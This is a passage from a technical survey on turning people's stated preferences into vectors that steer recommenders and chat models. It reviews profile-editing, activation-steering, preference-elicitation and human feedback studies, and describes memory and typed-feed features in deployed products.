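These effects are far larger than the two percentage points by which UPR's crime films gained ground. All four versions learned from choices, though, and the last one barely raised the new favourite. It kept 84% of the best version's accuracy but only 9% of its response to the edit. Learning from choices seems to make useful edits possible without guaranteeing them, and a test of accuracy would hardly have revealed the difference. (Each row is a single training run, so the smaller gaps may not be reliable.)

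A version of TEARS with no behavioural recommender is a better comparison for UPR, since both use only the profile, and it also responded well. In a second experiment, GPT-4-turbo took a film ranked between 100th and 500th, described its plot or themes in five words, and replaced one sentence of the summary with one about them. The film typically rose by tens of places, and the text-only version was among the strongest. This supports Mamie and van den Bergh's diagnosis, although TEARS also differs from UPR in its text encoder, its summaries and how it scores items.

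The third experiment used a short instruction as the entire summary, mixed with the person's behaviour at α = 0.5. "More {genre} movies" worked for the ten most common genres. "Less {genre} movies" was much harder, because naming a genre tended to raise it in the recommendations. The earlier prediction tests had shown the same problem with negation. Penaloza and colleagues avoided it by encoding the phrase and subtracting its vector from the behaviour vector, (z_r − z_s)/2. This works only if another program has already recognised the sentence as a dislike.

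### Adding and removing one attribute

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents CCBR, the successor to TEARS. CCBR builds profiles from product photographs, film trailers and songs. Multimodal models describe each item without knowing its title or artist, and a language model combines the descriptions into a profile.

CCBR's text encoder first learns to predict the mix of tags, such as genres or colours, in the person's history. It then learns to place the profile's vector close to that person's vector in a frozen recommender and further from other people's vectors, much as BLUE's reward pulls a profile towards the right item and away from wrong ones. A copy of the recommender's decoder also learns to predict the person's choices from the profile.

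To test whether editing a profile changes recommendations as intended, Öncel and colleagues had a language model add one missing attribute to a profile or remove one that was there. They measured the change in the share of the top 20 recommendations that had the attribute, so going from 4 comedies to 9 would count as +0.25. Both kinds of edit moved recommendations in the intended direction with all seven recommenders they tried. CCBR responded more strongly than TEARS wherever they compared the two. They set α to 0.5 for TEARS when comparing accuracy, and if they did the same here, each edit left half of TEARS's vector unchanged, which could explain some of the difference.

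The effect depended on how common an attribute was. Edits to clothing profiles worked well for socks and boots but had almost no effect for slippers and swimwear sets, which are rarer. Drama was also hard to add or remove, but because it is too common. Half of the films have that tag, often together with others. Even a perfect encoder would be unlikely to increase slipper recommendations much if the decoder had rarely learned to rank slippers highly. This suggests that people with unusual tastes would benefit less from describing them in a profile, even though they may have the most to describe.

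CCBR can be trained to respond to stated dislikes. Its usual profiles describe only what people like, and changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" didn't reliably reduce the amount of horror recommended. Öncel and colleagues then trained a second version on profiles that also described dislikes, based on films the person had rated 2 or lower. The same edit now consistently reduced the targeted genre, even though the underlying recommender was still trained only on films people liked. So at least part of the negation problem comes from training data without dislikes, and the usual records of purchases and plays contain none.

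The editable profile makes recommendations worse, by an amount that varies by domain. NDCG@100 fell from 0.515 to 0.496 on films with one recommender, and from 0.462 to 0.313 on music with another, a loss of about a third. Öncel and colleagues' claim that CCBR doesn't significantly worsen performance is reasonable for films but not for music, although a newer text encoder recovered part of the loss.

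Neither system's tests fully show whether an edit leaves other tastes unchanged. Two language models judged that at least 98% of the clothing edits kept the rest of the profile intact, but this covers only the text, not the recommendations. A top-20 list has a fixed length, so adding crime films must displace other films, and a better test would check what kind of crime films were added. If the person's profile also says they like slow French films, the new entries should be slower and more often French than crime films in general. CCBR's encoder was also trained to predict the same tags that the edits changed, so edits about anything else, such as "nothing that reminds me of work", may have less effect.

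### A slider from budget to luxury

In chat models, researchers edit the activations. For *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write some answers to suit someone who wants luxury and others to suit someone on a budget. They recorded a smaller model's activations for both sets and fitted a logistic regression to tell them apart. The regression's coefficients form the direction v. While the model answers a new question, they add d·v to its activations, where d is positive for luxury and negative for budget. They built similar directions for four other preferences, including touristy versus hipster places.

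They measured the result by comparing each answer's embedding with embeddings of Yelp reviews:

effect = cos(answer, luxury reviews) − cos(answer, budget reviews).

In five models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters, the effect rose with d over a limited range, beyond which the quality of the text deteriorated. Even within that range, steering could override what people typed. Adding a sentence about cost to the question significantly changed the measured effect in only one of the five models. The user study used that model, because a chatbot steered towards budget restaurants must still respond to a user who says they want to treat themselves.

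Fourteen participants rated their own preferences from 1 to 10, then planned gifts, holidays and meals with four chatbots. One chatbot used only prompts. SELECT had a slider for d, CALIBRATE set d by having the participant choose between pairs of answers, and LEARN adjusted d after messages such as "they're too expensive". The table shows two correlations for each chatbot.

| Chatbot | Self-rated preference and answers | Steering strength and answers |
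|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 0.11 | – |
| SELECT | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| CALIBRATE | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| LEARN | 0.26 | 0.40 |

Bo and colleagues cautiously conclude that steering can match answers to preferences better than prompting alone, but the evidence is weaker than the first column suggests. CALIBRATE matched participants best, yet its answers were unrelated to the strength it had set, so something other than steering must have produced the match. One participant, whose calibration settled on a strong preference for budget gifts, then kept asking for luxury ones. The reported significance levels also imply that the study counted each conversation turn as a separate observation. With 14 independent observations, a correlation of 0.46 would have a p-value of about 0.1.

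Participants didn't rate any steered chatbot significantly higher than the prompted one for satisfaction, control or likelihood of using it again, but they expected the steered ones to remember their preferences better. Each participant rated a steered chatbot highest, which is encouraging, though three of the four chatbots were steered.

The three steered versions obtain a number from a person in different ways. In SELECT, the person sets the number with a slider, while CALIBRATE infers it from their choices and LEARN infers it from their words. LEARN, the only version that encodes preference statements, had the weakest match of the three, but its update rule was a simple prototype and the study is too small to rank them. The slider does record the size of the weight, which an ordinary sentence omits. However, one participant complained that the chatbot and the user may understand the scale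 differently.

### What else changes

In the linear model of the first section, raising the weight on calm doesn't change the weight on funny. Adding a direction to a chat model's activations is much less selective. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours, each from 1 to 4. They used 96 prompts, five strengths and four answers per strength.

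Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, typically a change of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so disturbing the model doesn't alone explain the side effects. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance. Someone whose vector is set for more initiative may therefore also get longer explanations they didn't want.

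*Why Steering Works* (2026) models the log-odds of a preference as depending on ω·Δh, where Δh is the vector added and ω is a preference vector in activation space. In this model, adding a Δh perpendicular to ω shouldn't change the preference. But ω, which registers a behaviour, may differ from the direction that someone adds to produce it, so the similarity between two directions may not predict these effects.

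Suppose we steer towards thoroughness by adding (1, 0) and towards admitting uncertainty by adding (0, 1). We measure thoroughness by the dot product with (1, −0.5) and admitted uncertainty by the dot product with (0.5, 1). Adding either direction raises its intended behaviour by 1. Steering towards thoroughness also raises admitted uncertainty by 0.5, but steering towards admitted uncertainty lowers thoroughness by 0.5. We can't detect these side effects from the cosine between the two added directions, which is 0.

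Ong and colleagues found this asymmetry in one of their models. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several alternatives 23%. They did better by estimating how a direction changes as it passes through the model and then applying a separate probe for each behaviour. This method correctly predicted the sign of the major side effects in 68% to 78% of cases, without any steering.

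### Several preferences at once

People have more than one preference, so a system has to add several directions together. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the sum as h′ = h + Dα, where the columns of D are the directions and α now lists a strength for each. It notes that earlier methods use the person's preference vector w directly as α. The paper instead looks for a matrix H that converts w into α, so that α = Hw.

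In the example above, someone who wants more thoroughness and no change in admitted uncertainty has w = (1, 0). Using those numbers as steering strengths would raise thoroughness by 1 and admitted uncertainty by 0.5. Strengths of 0.8 and −0.4 give the intended result, since 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. An encoder could thus interpret the person's words perfectly and still produce the wrong behaviour, because the numbers that describe the person's preferences differ from the strengths needed to steer the model.

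Another approach is to make the directions perpendicular before adding them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that this reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it. Warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate, apparently because some examples written to show one also showed the other. Ong and colleagues' results suggest that interference also remains because perpendicular directions can still have side effects.

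Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 writing preferences from a benchmark by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues. They built each vector from answers that did or didn't show the trait, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Formal tone, rhetorical questions and step-by-step structure were among the easiest to produce in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Rhyme matters mainly at the end of a line, but the same vector is added to every word. Increasing the vector's strength didn't solve the problem because it often made the text incoherent.

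Many directions also worked less well on new tasks. Subbiah and colleagues derived directions from short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking, and applied them to emails and summaries. Several traits weakened considerably, especially in summaries, though tweet style became stronger. Some of the change may come from the scoring, because the new tasks used a different judge and scale. The team also combined up to four directions with four methods, including making them perpendicular and adding them at different layers. With every method, the traits weakened as the number of directions grew, and settings that preserved them made the text less coherent.

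*FleetPilot* (2026) computes a new direction for each question from the person's history, instead of using a fixed user vector, and keeps relevant text from that history in the prompt. This could help with transfer, because the direction comes from evidence that suits the task. But, as with a prompt, there is no stable user vector to decode or correct.

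## Experiments with people who check and correct the model

Language models made most of the edits in the previous section's tests of profiles, and the people whose profiles they changed never saw the results. Wojtowicz and colleagues developed a method, weights to words, that lets people do the checking themselves. It shows a person what it has inferred from each choice, accepts corrections and adjusts the person's preference vector, so it translates in both directions. They tested it on about 900 people.

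### Names first, directions second

Weights to words needs a basis of named directions before anyone uses it. To build one for films, the program samples 100 pairs from a catalogue, some with similar embeddings and some with very different ones. For each pair, it prompts a language model to list five reasons why people in a large, varied group might prefer each film. The reasons must be short and general, such as "Drawn to slow-building atmospheric tension", and can't name the films.

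This produces about 1,000 reasons. The language model merges them into roughly 50 themes, then condenses those into named dimensions. Each dimension has to be a single quality that a film can have more or less of. "Humour versus horror" isn't allowed, because it would make every frightening film count as unfunny. The ten film dimensions used in the experiments include humour intensity, emotional depth and family-friendly content.

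The language model then scores the films on each dimension by comparing them in pairs. Each film appears in about 30 comparisons. The model judges every pair twice, once in each order, and the program discards judgements that change with the order. A Bradley–Terry model turns the remaining wins and losses into a score s_k(x) for film x on dimension k, much as Göpfert and colleagues did with people's tags.

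The last step finds a direction v_k in the embedding space that reproduces the scores, by minimising

Σₓ (s_k(x) − v_k·φ(x))² + α‖v_k‖².

Each embedding has 4,096 numbers but there are only 100 films, so many directions would fit the scores perfectly. The penalty α favours short ones. The program then rescales each direction to length 1.

This method starts with a name and then finds a direction for it, but the direction can still represent the named quality poorly. As a check, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared each direction with a simpler one, the average embedding of the highest-scoring films minus that of the lowest-scoring films. For the film dimensions, the cosines between the two were 0.56 to 0.70, which is far above chance but still means that two sensible ways of locating "humour" gave noticeably different directions. Both also relied on the same language model's scores, which nobody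 checked against an outside classification.

The basis leaves out most of the ways options differ. The ten film dimensions cover 14.6% of the variation in the differences between films' embeddings, less than half of what the ten best unnamed directions would cover. For example, no film dimension can express a refusal to read subtitles. For chatbot responses, 15 named dimensions cover only 6.2%, and they overlap more than the film dimensions do.

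### Corrections as a prior

The preference vector θ now has one entry per named dimension. For choice t, let u_t be the chosen option's values on these dimensions minus the rejected option's. The Bradley–Terry probability of the choice is then σ(θ·u_t). After each choice, the program displays a sentence about each of the three dimensions on which the options differ most, relative to what is typical for each dimension. One such sentence is "You aren't into action intensity".

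These sentences are guesses from a single pair. If the chosen film is much funnier than the rejected one, the program suggests that the person loves humour, even if they chose the film for its plot. One group of participants could confirm or remove each suggestion, and another could change the level of preference it stated, which for films ranged from "prefer to skip" through "indifferent" to "love".

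Each level stands for a number, with 0 for indifference, and a removed suggestion also counts as 0. The program averages the numbers for each dimension over the choices where it appeared. It then rescales the resulting list to the length of the vector fitted to the choices alone, which gives θ̄. Up to constant factors, the final estimate is the θ that minimises

−Σ_t ln σ(θ·u_t) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

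The first term rewards predicting the choices, the second keeps the vector short, and the third pulls it towards the feedback. This is equivalent to starting with a bell curve of plausible vectors whose centre lies in the direction of θ̄, then updating on the choices. A larger μ gives more weight to what the person said.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, calm and funny, and a person picks film A = (1, 0) over film B = (0, 1), so u = (1, −1). With λ = 0.2 and no feedback, the best fit is θ = (0.82, −0.82), which attributes the choice equally to liking calm films and disliking funny ones. The person then affirms the suggestion about calm and removes the one about funny. This gives a feedback direction of (1, 0), which is rescaled to θ̄ = (1.16, 0). With μ = 1, the new fit is (1.14, −0.18). The predicted probability of the person's choice falls only from 84% to 79%, and the choice is now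 attributed mostly to a taste for calm.

After the rescaling, the person's words determine only the relative sizes of the weights in θ̄, and the overall length comes from their choices. Someone who loves everything they are asked about therefore gets much the same prior as someone who merely likes it all. This is reasonable, because statements don't fix the size of a weight.

Affirming a suggestion adds little new information, because the program derived the suggestion from the choice. A participant who affirmed everything would still produce a θ̄, but it would come entirely from choices that the first term already uses. Some of the benefit of feedback could therefore come from using the same choices in a second way. Running the method with a program that affirms every suggestion would measure how much.

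### Twenty choices

In the first experiment, 450 people judged pairs of actions in everyday moral dilemmas, answering "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" In the second, 449 people picked which of two films they would rather watch. Everyone made 20 choices after five practice rounds that explained the dimensions. About a third of each sample gave no feedback, a third could affirm or remove suggestions, and a third could adjust the level of the suggestions.

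Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance. They measured accuracy by fitting the model to 19 of a person's choices, predicting the remaining one, and repeating this for each choice. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. The results without feedback compare named dimensions with ten random directions, and the results with feedback compare named dimensions with and without the feedback. "Tuned" and "live" refer to two choices of settings such as μ and λ. The last column shows how strongly participants preferred the summary that used their feedback, where 0 means no preference.

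| Experiment and group | People | Accuracy, tuned | Accuracy, live | Preference for summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, no feedback | 153 | +8.1 | +7.3 | – |
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 146 | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, adjust level | 151 | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Films, no feedback | 152 | +6.8 | +4.6 | – |
| Films, affirm or remove | 151 | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +1.07 |
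| Films, adjust level | 146 | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.37 |

The gains over random directions are large, but random directions are a weak baseline. On average, ten random directions capture 10/4,096 of the variation between options, or 0.24%, compared with about 15% for the named directions. A penalised model fitted to all 4,096 numbers would be closer to what a recommender normally uses.

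Principal components, the unnamed directions along which the options vary most, are a better comparison. With ten of each, the named dimensions predicted choices better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. Using named dimensions therefore didn't reduce accuracy, which is important because the method is meant to be readable. But on films the gain over random directions doesn't seem to come from the names, since unnamed directions did as well when films differed a lot along them.

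The choice of settings matters more for the feedback. To get the tuned results, Wojtowicz and colleagues divided the participants into five subsets after the experiment, found the best settings on four and scored them on the fifth, in rotation. This guards against picking settings that did well only by luck. But the tuned results estimate how well the method could work after a pilot study, not how well the models that participants saw worked. The settings used during the experiment generally gave the feedback too much weight, and under those settings only the affirm-or-remove group on dilemmas gained significantly from feedback.

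Simulated participants show how much a person's corrections could have helped. Wojtowicz and colleagues gave each one two or three strong preferences and had them answer correctly 90% of the time. With the settings used for real participants, affirming or removing suggestions improved accuracy by 3.7 points on dilemmas and 1.2 on films, while adjusting levels improved it by 5.7 and 1.2. All four gains are at least twice what real people achieved. With only 50 simulated participants per group, the exact ratios aren't reliable, but real people probably make errors more than 10% of the time, or make less random ones.

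Feedback helped most when the model had seen few choices. By the twentieth, the models with and without it had largely converged.

### Summaries that people preferred

PReF's volunteers judged responses chosen with their own weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues also asked people to judge a description of the weights. After the 20 choices, participants in the feedback groups compared two summaries of the dimensions they valued most and least, one from the model that used their feedback and one from the model that ignored it.

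All four groups preferred the summary that used their feedback, and the preference was about twice as strong on films as on dilemmas. But affirming or removing suggestions on films did not improve accuracy (−0.7 points when tuned). The participants who did so still preferred the resulting summary by 1.07 and rated the model's predictions as more accurate.

Participants saw summaries made with the live settings, so the gap between how much they liked the summaries and how much accuracy improved is wider than it appears from the tuned figures. At the live settings, neither kind of feedback significantly improved accuracy on films. The group that liked its summaries most, at +1.37, had a model that predicted its choices about half a point better. Of the four groups, the two that preferred their summaries most had the smallest gains in accuracy.

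Recognition probably explains much of this. Someone who has set humour to "love" on six screens will find a summary with humour at the top convincing because it repeats what they just said, so the comparison partly tests whether the program recorded their corrections. Recognition is less of a problem when people rate predictions, but each participant rated only one prediction from each model. The predicted option was also highlighted when they rated it, which may have influenced their ratings.

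The preferred summaries may still have been accurate. Choices between films are noisy, and because of the inversion problem, a summary could describe what someone wants better than it predicts what they pick. But a developer who measured only whether users liked their profiles could unknowingly adopt a change that made predictions worse.

A stricter test would be to ask strangers to predict the person's next choices from the summary, as Gao and colleagues did with their profiles. Strangers couldn't recognise their own corrections in the summary, because they haven't made any.

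### Letting the model ask

The questions in Weights to words can cover only the dimensions it has already named. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) had proposed using a language model to choose the questions. Its method, GATE, addresses the problem that people's preferences are fuzzy and their introspection is imperfect. Users who write a prompt have to think of everything relevant themselves. Labelling examples is easier, but reveals preferences only through the examples shown. In GATE, the model generates open-ended questions for the user, then uses the transcript to make decisions on the user's behalf.

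Even a readable transcript doesn't clearly state what the model has concluded. CLIPR, the method in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), therefore has a language model condense the conversation into a numbered list of rules. The model first reads some examples of the tasks ahead, such as fetching a drink, and looks for qualities on which the options differ. It then asks about these qualities until it judges that it has enough information or reaches a limit on questions.

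One of the resulting rules was "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch; morning is fine." A vector would need a combined feature for caffeine and time of day, as it did for the diner's choice of wine. Rules can express this condition directly, but they don't specify trade-offs. If the person also wants all drinks cold and the kitchen has only iced coffee and hot herbal tea, the list doesn't determine which rule should take priority at 3 p.m.

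CLIPR asks for more information only when its decisions get unexpectedly worse. It keeps a history of its accuracy in each batch of decisions, and considers a new question if

average accuracy − latest accuracy > α × standard deviation,

with α usually set to 1.5. The average and standard deviation include the latest batch, which makes the check insensitive early on. After two batches at 90% and one at 0%, the average is 60% and the standard deviation 42%, so the drop is only 1.41 standard deviations and CLIPR asks nothing.

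If the user's answer leads to revised rules, CLIPR tests them on the decisions it has made since its last review and keeps them only if they are at least as accurate as the old ones. To test this safeguard, Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user give deliberately false answers. CLIPR proposed 33 revisions based on these answers and accepted 8. A false rule can pass the check if it doesn't affect any of the decisions it is tested on.

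In tests with simulated users, CLIPR's rules led to the preferred action more often than GATE's transcripts did on all three datasets. CLIPR scored 83% to GATE's 64% on kitchen tasks, 48% to 34% on tidying a house, and 67% to 60% on fetching objects. Rules that one language model wrote often worked unchanged in another. This is a practical advantage over a preference vector, which has no meaning in a model with different axes.

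Hyk and Saisubramanian then had 30 people aged 18 to 30 try three methods in a kitchen setting. On scenarios like those used for the questions, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time and GATE 69.5%. On less familiar scenarios, the scores were 87.3% and 85.3%, not a significant difference. Some of CLIPR's lead may come from its clarifying questions, which GATE doesn't ask after the first conversation. With a simulated user and up to 15 turns of conversation, GATE scored 100% and CLIPR 94.6% on the familiar scenarios.

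Of the 30 participants, 29 agreed that the rules accurately represented their preferences. Hyk and Saisubramanian take this as confirmation that the rules are faithful, but the film experiment and the 16% of familiar scenarios in which CLIPR chose wrongly are reasons for caution. The study also used the same preference profile for every method and labelled one action correct in each scenario. Its accuracy figures therefore measure how well a method applies given preferences more than whether it can discover what a particular person likes.

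The best kind of question may change during a conversation. In a preliminary study for *When and How to Ask* (2026), participants read scenarios in which the user's needs ranged from vague to clearly defined, and picked the response they would want from a recommender. When the need was vague, they mostly favoured questions about attributes, such as "Do you want something funny?" As it became clearer, they increasingly favoured reacting to specific items. A system that moved from statements to comparisons would learn the signs of the weights first and their sizes later.

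People seem happy to state preferences when they can see the effect. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, tried a recommender that accepts typed requests. They found the typed controls valuable and relied less on the ordinary filters, without reporting significantly more effort. One participant first wrote a detailed request, then decided she didn't want exactly what she had asked for and saw value in "deliberately underspecifying" it. An encoder would misrepresent her preferences if it treated everything she left out as indifference, or if it asked questions until nothing was left open.

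### Writing preferences down or showing them by choosing

Asking people to describe their preferences makes sense only if the descriptions give a model information that a few choices wouldn't. In an early study of this question, Sanner and colleagues found that when a recommender had little data about a person, language models using only the person's written description of their preferences made recommendations competitive with those of standard methods using the films the person liked. The language models needed either no training for the task or only a few examples.

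Ellis and Huang (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. They asked 267 people to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. People could look back at their choices while writing, and a bonus payment could depend on how well the agent chose. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's instructions and another received their 13 choices. Both then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

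| What the predictor received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| An economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The instructions added 6 points and the choices added 9. Two well-chosen lottery pairs were enough to match the instructions, but two easy pairs, where almost everyone chooses the same lottery, were not. The economic model in the last row is a very small preference vector, essentially one number for how much the person dislikes risk and another for how consistently they choose. It did as well as Claude with the full list of choices.

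Text can convey this information, since instructions written by Claude did nearly as well as the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People wrote about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, whereas Claude wrote about expected value. Ellis and Huang conclude that the problem lies in putting preferences into words. Their data fit this conclusion, but it depends somewhat on which model writes the instructions in people's place, because those written by GPT-5.4 scored 71%, no better than people's.

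Written instructions worked worst for people whose choices didn't fit a simple utility function. For example, someone might prefer a certain $10 to an 80% chance of $15, but prefer a 20% chance of $15 to a 25% chance of $10. The second pair divides both probabilities in the first by four, so under expected utility theory the preference shouldn't reverse. Each such pattern a person showed lowered the accuracy of predictions from their instructions by 4.1 points and from their choices by 2.6. This person would have to explain how they treat certainty as well as how much they value money, which few people would think to do.

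People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When asked to choose one of the two agents to make their decisions, 56% of those for whom the agents' scores differed picked the one that scored higher, which isn't significantly more than half. This test is a little unfair to them because, with only 13 questions, one correct prediction is worth 7.7 points, so luck often determined which agent scored higher for a given person. But the people who chose the agent with their instructions believed on average that it was more accurate than the other agent, when on average it was less accurate.

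Lotteries differ only in their prizes and probabilities, so words can't help much. Chatbot responses differ in many more ways. Using PRISM data, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared 1,396 participants' ratings of how much seven qualities, such as creativity and factuality, mattered to them with the scores the same people gave to 29,347 responses. The reward-model papers had not made this comparison.

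The stated ratings differed little between people. Helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100 and factuality 89, so Chen and colleagues looked at which qualities each person rated above their own average. People who prioritised a quality did not favour responses that scored higher on a simple measure of it computed from the text, but they did favour responses from models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality.

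An encoder can therefore interpret the word "creative" correctly and still put the weight on the wrong features, if the features it associates with creativity aren't the ones readers respond to. Chen and colleagues raise another possible explanation, which is that some models are better in general and readers credit them with every good quality.

Concrete requests were more informative than abstract priorities. Participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave less weight to length when they scored responses, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict this weight. The survey never mentioned features such as length, formatting and the wording of refusals, but these were at least as strongly related to the scores as the text measures of the seven qualities.

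People also differed in stable ways, especially over length, but with a median of six conversations per person, the estimates of their individual weights were poor. Adding personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of shared preferences improved it by 1.11 points. Eldagla and colleagues had found similar results on different data, using only people's choices.

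## What deployed systems store, and why translation lags

The largest human study described so far had about 1,400 participants. Products that accept preference statements have far more users, but companies publish much less about how these products work.

### Assistants that remember

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The older kind is a list of separate saved memories, which users can read and delete. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The newer kind is a summary that ChatGPT keeps updating from past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

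Users can correct the summary by highlighting a passage and typing what is wrong with it, so this profile needs no decoder. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how remembered information reaches the language model. The simplest way would be to add the relevant sentences to the prompt, which would fit OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT decides which information is relevant to a response.

The summary is readable, but OpenAI warns that it may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, and that the sources listed under a response may not include everything that shaped the response. A user who corrects every error in the summary may therefore miss others that affect the answers.

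A model may not follow a preference even when it is stored as text. OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory partly by checking whether it acts consistently with a stated preference, such as being vegetarian. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, preference adherence rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. "I'm vegetarian" is easy to parse, so many of the remaining failures probably occur when the system stores, selects or applies the information.

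### Feeds that accept typed requests

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" translates in both directions, at least for topics. It shows people an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and lets them type topics they want to see more or less of. Instagram announced it for short videos in *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) and extended it to the whole app in June 2026. Posts recommended because of a listed interest now carry a label such as "From Running".

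On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can ask for more or less of something in a public post that starts with "Dear Algo". According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request adjusts the user's feed for three days, and others can repost it to apply it to their own feeds.

YouTube offers users in the United States an experimental custom feed based on a typed prompt, such as a request for guided meditations under ten minutes. The prompt expires after 30 days of inactivity. Social Media Today reports that a later update allows each user up to eight such feeds.

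Spotify has also started to accept corrections in words. Listeners can use a language model to change their Taste Profile, Spotify's account of what they like (Tom's Guide, *Spotify is finally letting you 'talk' to its algorithm*). A separate feature makes playlists from typed descriptions, and Spotify extended it to paying users in the United States and Canada in January 2026 (The Next Web, 2026).

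Meta, Instagram and YouTube don't explain in these announcements and help pages how the typed words reach the ranking model. An encoder could turn the request into a vector and add it to the user embedding, as TEARS does. Or a language model could match the request to a topic on a fixed list, and the ranker could then give posts on that topic a bonus. Instagram's labels fit this second design, though they don't rule out the first. The second design would lose the condition in a request like "less running, unless it's funny", because a list of topics has nowhere to store it.

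YouTube says that videos watched in the custom feed join the person's watch history and may influence their main recommendations. So the only documented way the typed sentence can affect those recommendations is through what the person watches. If someone types a request for toddlers' songs to get through one long car journey, their main recommendations may reflect the songs they watched but not the reason for the request.

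Some requests make sense only in combination with an existing user vector. heise online's *YouTube*, a news report on the launch, quotes the suggested prompt "Give me something different from what I normally see in my feed". To follow it, a system needs a record of what the person normally sees. Reversing their preference vector would be wrong, because someone tired of cooking videos doesn't necessarily want what they have always avoided.

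### Feeding a user vector to a language model

Companies that already have user embeddings can also give them to a language model without putting them into words. Huber, Fazelnia and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding-to-Prefix*, tested this at Spotify. For its music and podcast tests, each listener has an embedding c of 120 numbers, which Spotify updates as the person listens. A small adapter converts it into a vector p of the size that the language model uses for a token:

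p = W₂·LayerNorm(ReLU(W₁c)) + b.

LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard average and spread. The vector p then goes in front of the prompt as if it were one extra word. Training adjusts only the adapter, not the language model. ELM took a similar approach to describe the vector, whereas this model uses the vector to produce a playlist or a headline. *On the steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* had proposed a similar conversion in 2023, turning a persona's vector into prefix vectors that steer a frozen model towards that persona's opinions.

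The table shows four of the tests. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference headline. The music and podcast figures are relative improvements over the same model with no information about the user.

| Model's input about the user | Dialogue (perplexity) | Headlines (ROUGE-L) | Music (predicted engagement) | Podcasts (hit rate) |
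|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.40 | 14.66 | – | – |
| Text | 30.00 | – | – | +10.3% |
| A random user's vector | 26.56 | 14.79 | +5.0% | +0.7% |
| The right user's vector | 24.67 | 16.75 | +12.9% | +2.2% |
| Text and the right vector | – | – | – | +13.7% |

The dialogue test comes closest to encoding a preference statement. Crowdworkers had played characters described in a few sentences, and another language model turned each description into a vector of 2,048 numbers. This vector worked better than the description itself, but so did the vector of a randomly chosen character, which kept about 91% of the improvement over no information. The adapter had probably learned what these dialogues are like in general, which the frozen model couldn't learn from a prompt.

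Text can have the same generic benefit. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* reports that a description of the wrong persona worked better than no description, and suggests that personas share preferences and that their descriptions share wording. When the prefix was just a user's tag, the wrong tag gave no benefit.

The music result comes from a classifier that predicted whether each user would save the playlist, not from what listeners did. Huber and colleagues describe this as a way to compare methods before deploying them, and they report that gains on this measure have matched online gains in related experiments. The conference abstract of *Embedding‑to‑Prefix* refers to a 12.9% improvement in "user engagement" in a production setting and omits the word "predicted".

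The classifier also receives the user's embedding, according to an appendix. If that embedding reflects songs a parent plays for a toddler, the language model may add nursery rhymes to a playlist for work, and the classifier may predict that the parent will save the playlist. The two models would share the error, as ELM's ranker and film vectors did when they used the same text encoder.

Embedding-to-Prefix used production data, but none of this shows that it ran in production. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) cites the method, but a citation isn't evidence that the deployed system uses it.

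A year earlier, Google researchers tried a related idea in *User Embedding Model for Personalized Language Prompting* (Doddapaneni, Sayana and colleagues, 2024), using people's film histories from MovieLens. For each film, a text encoder made one vector for the title and genres, one for the user's rating and one for the description. A small transformer with 65 million weights turned the whole history into one vector per film, and these vectors went into the prompt in place of words. The researchers trained the transformer and the language model together to name the genres each person prefers.

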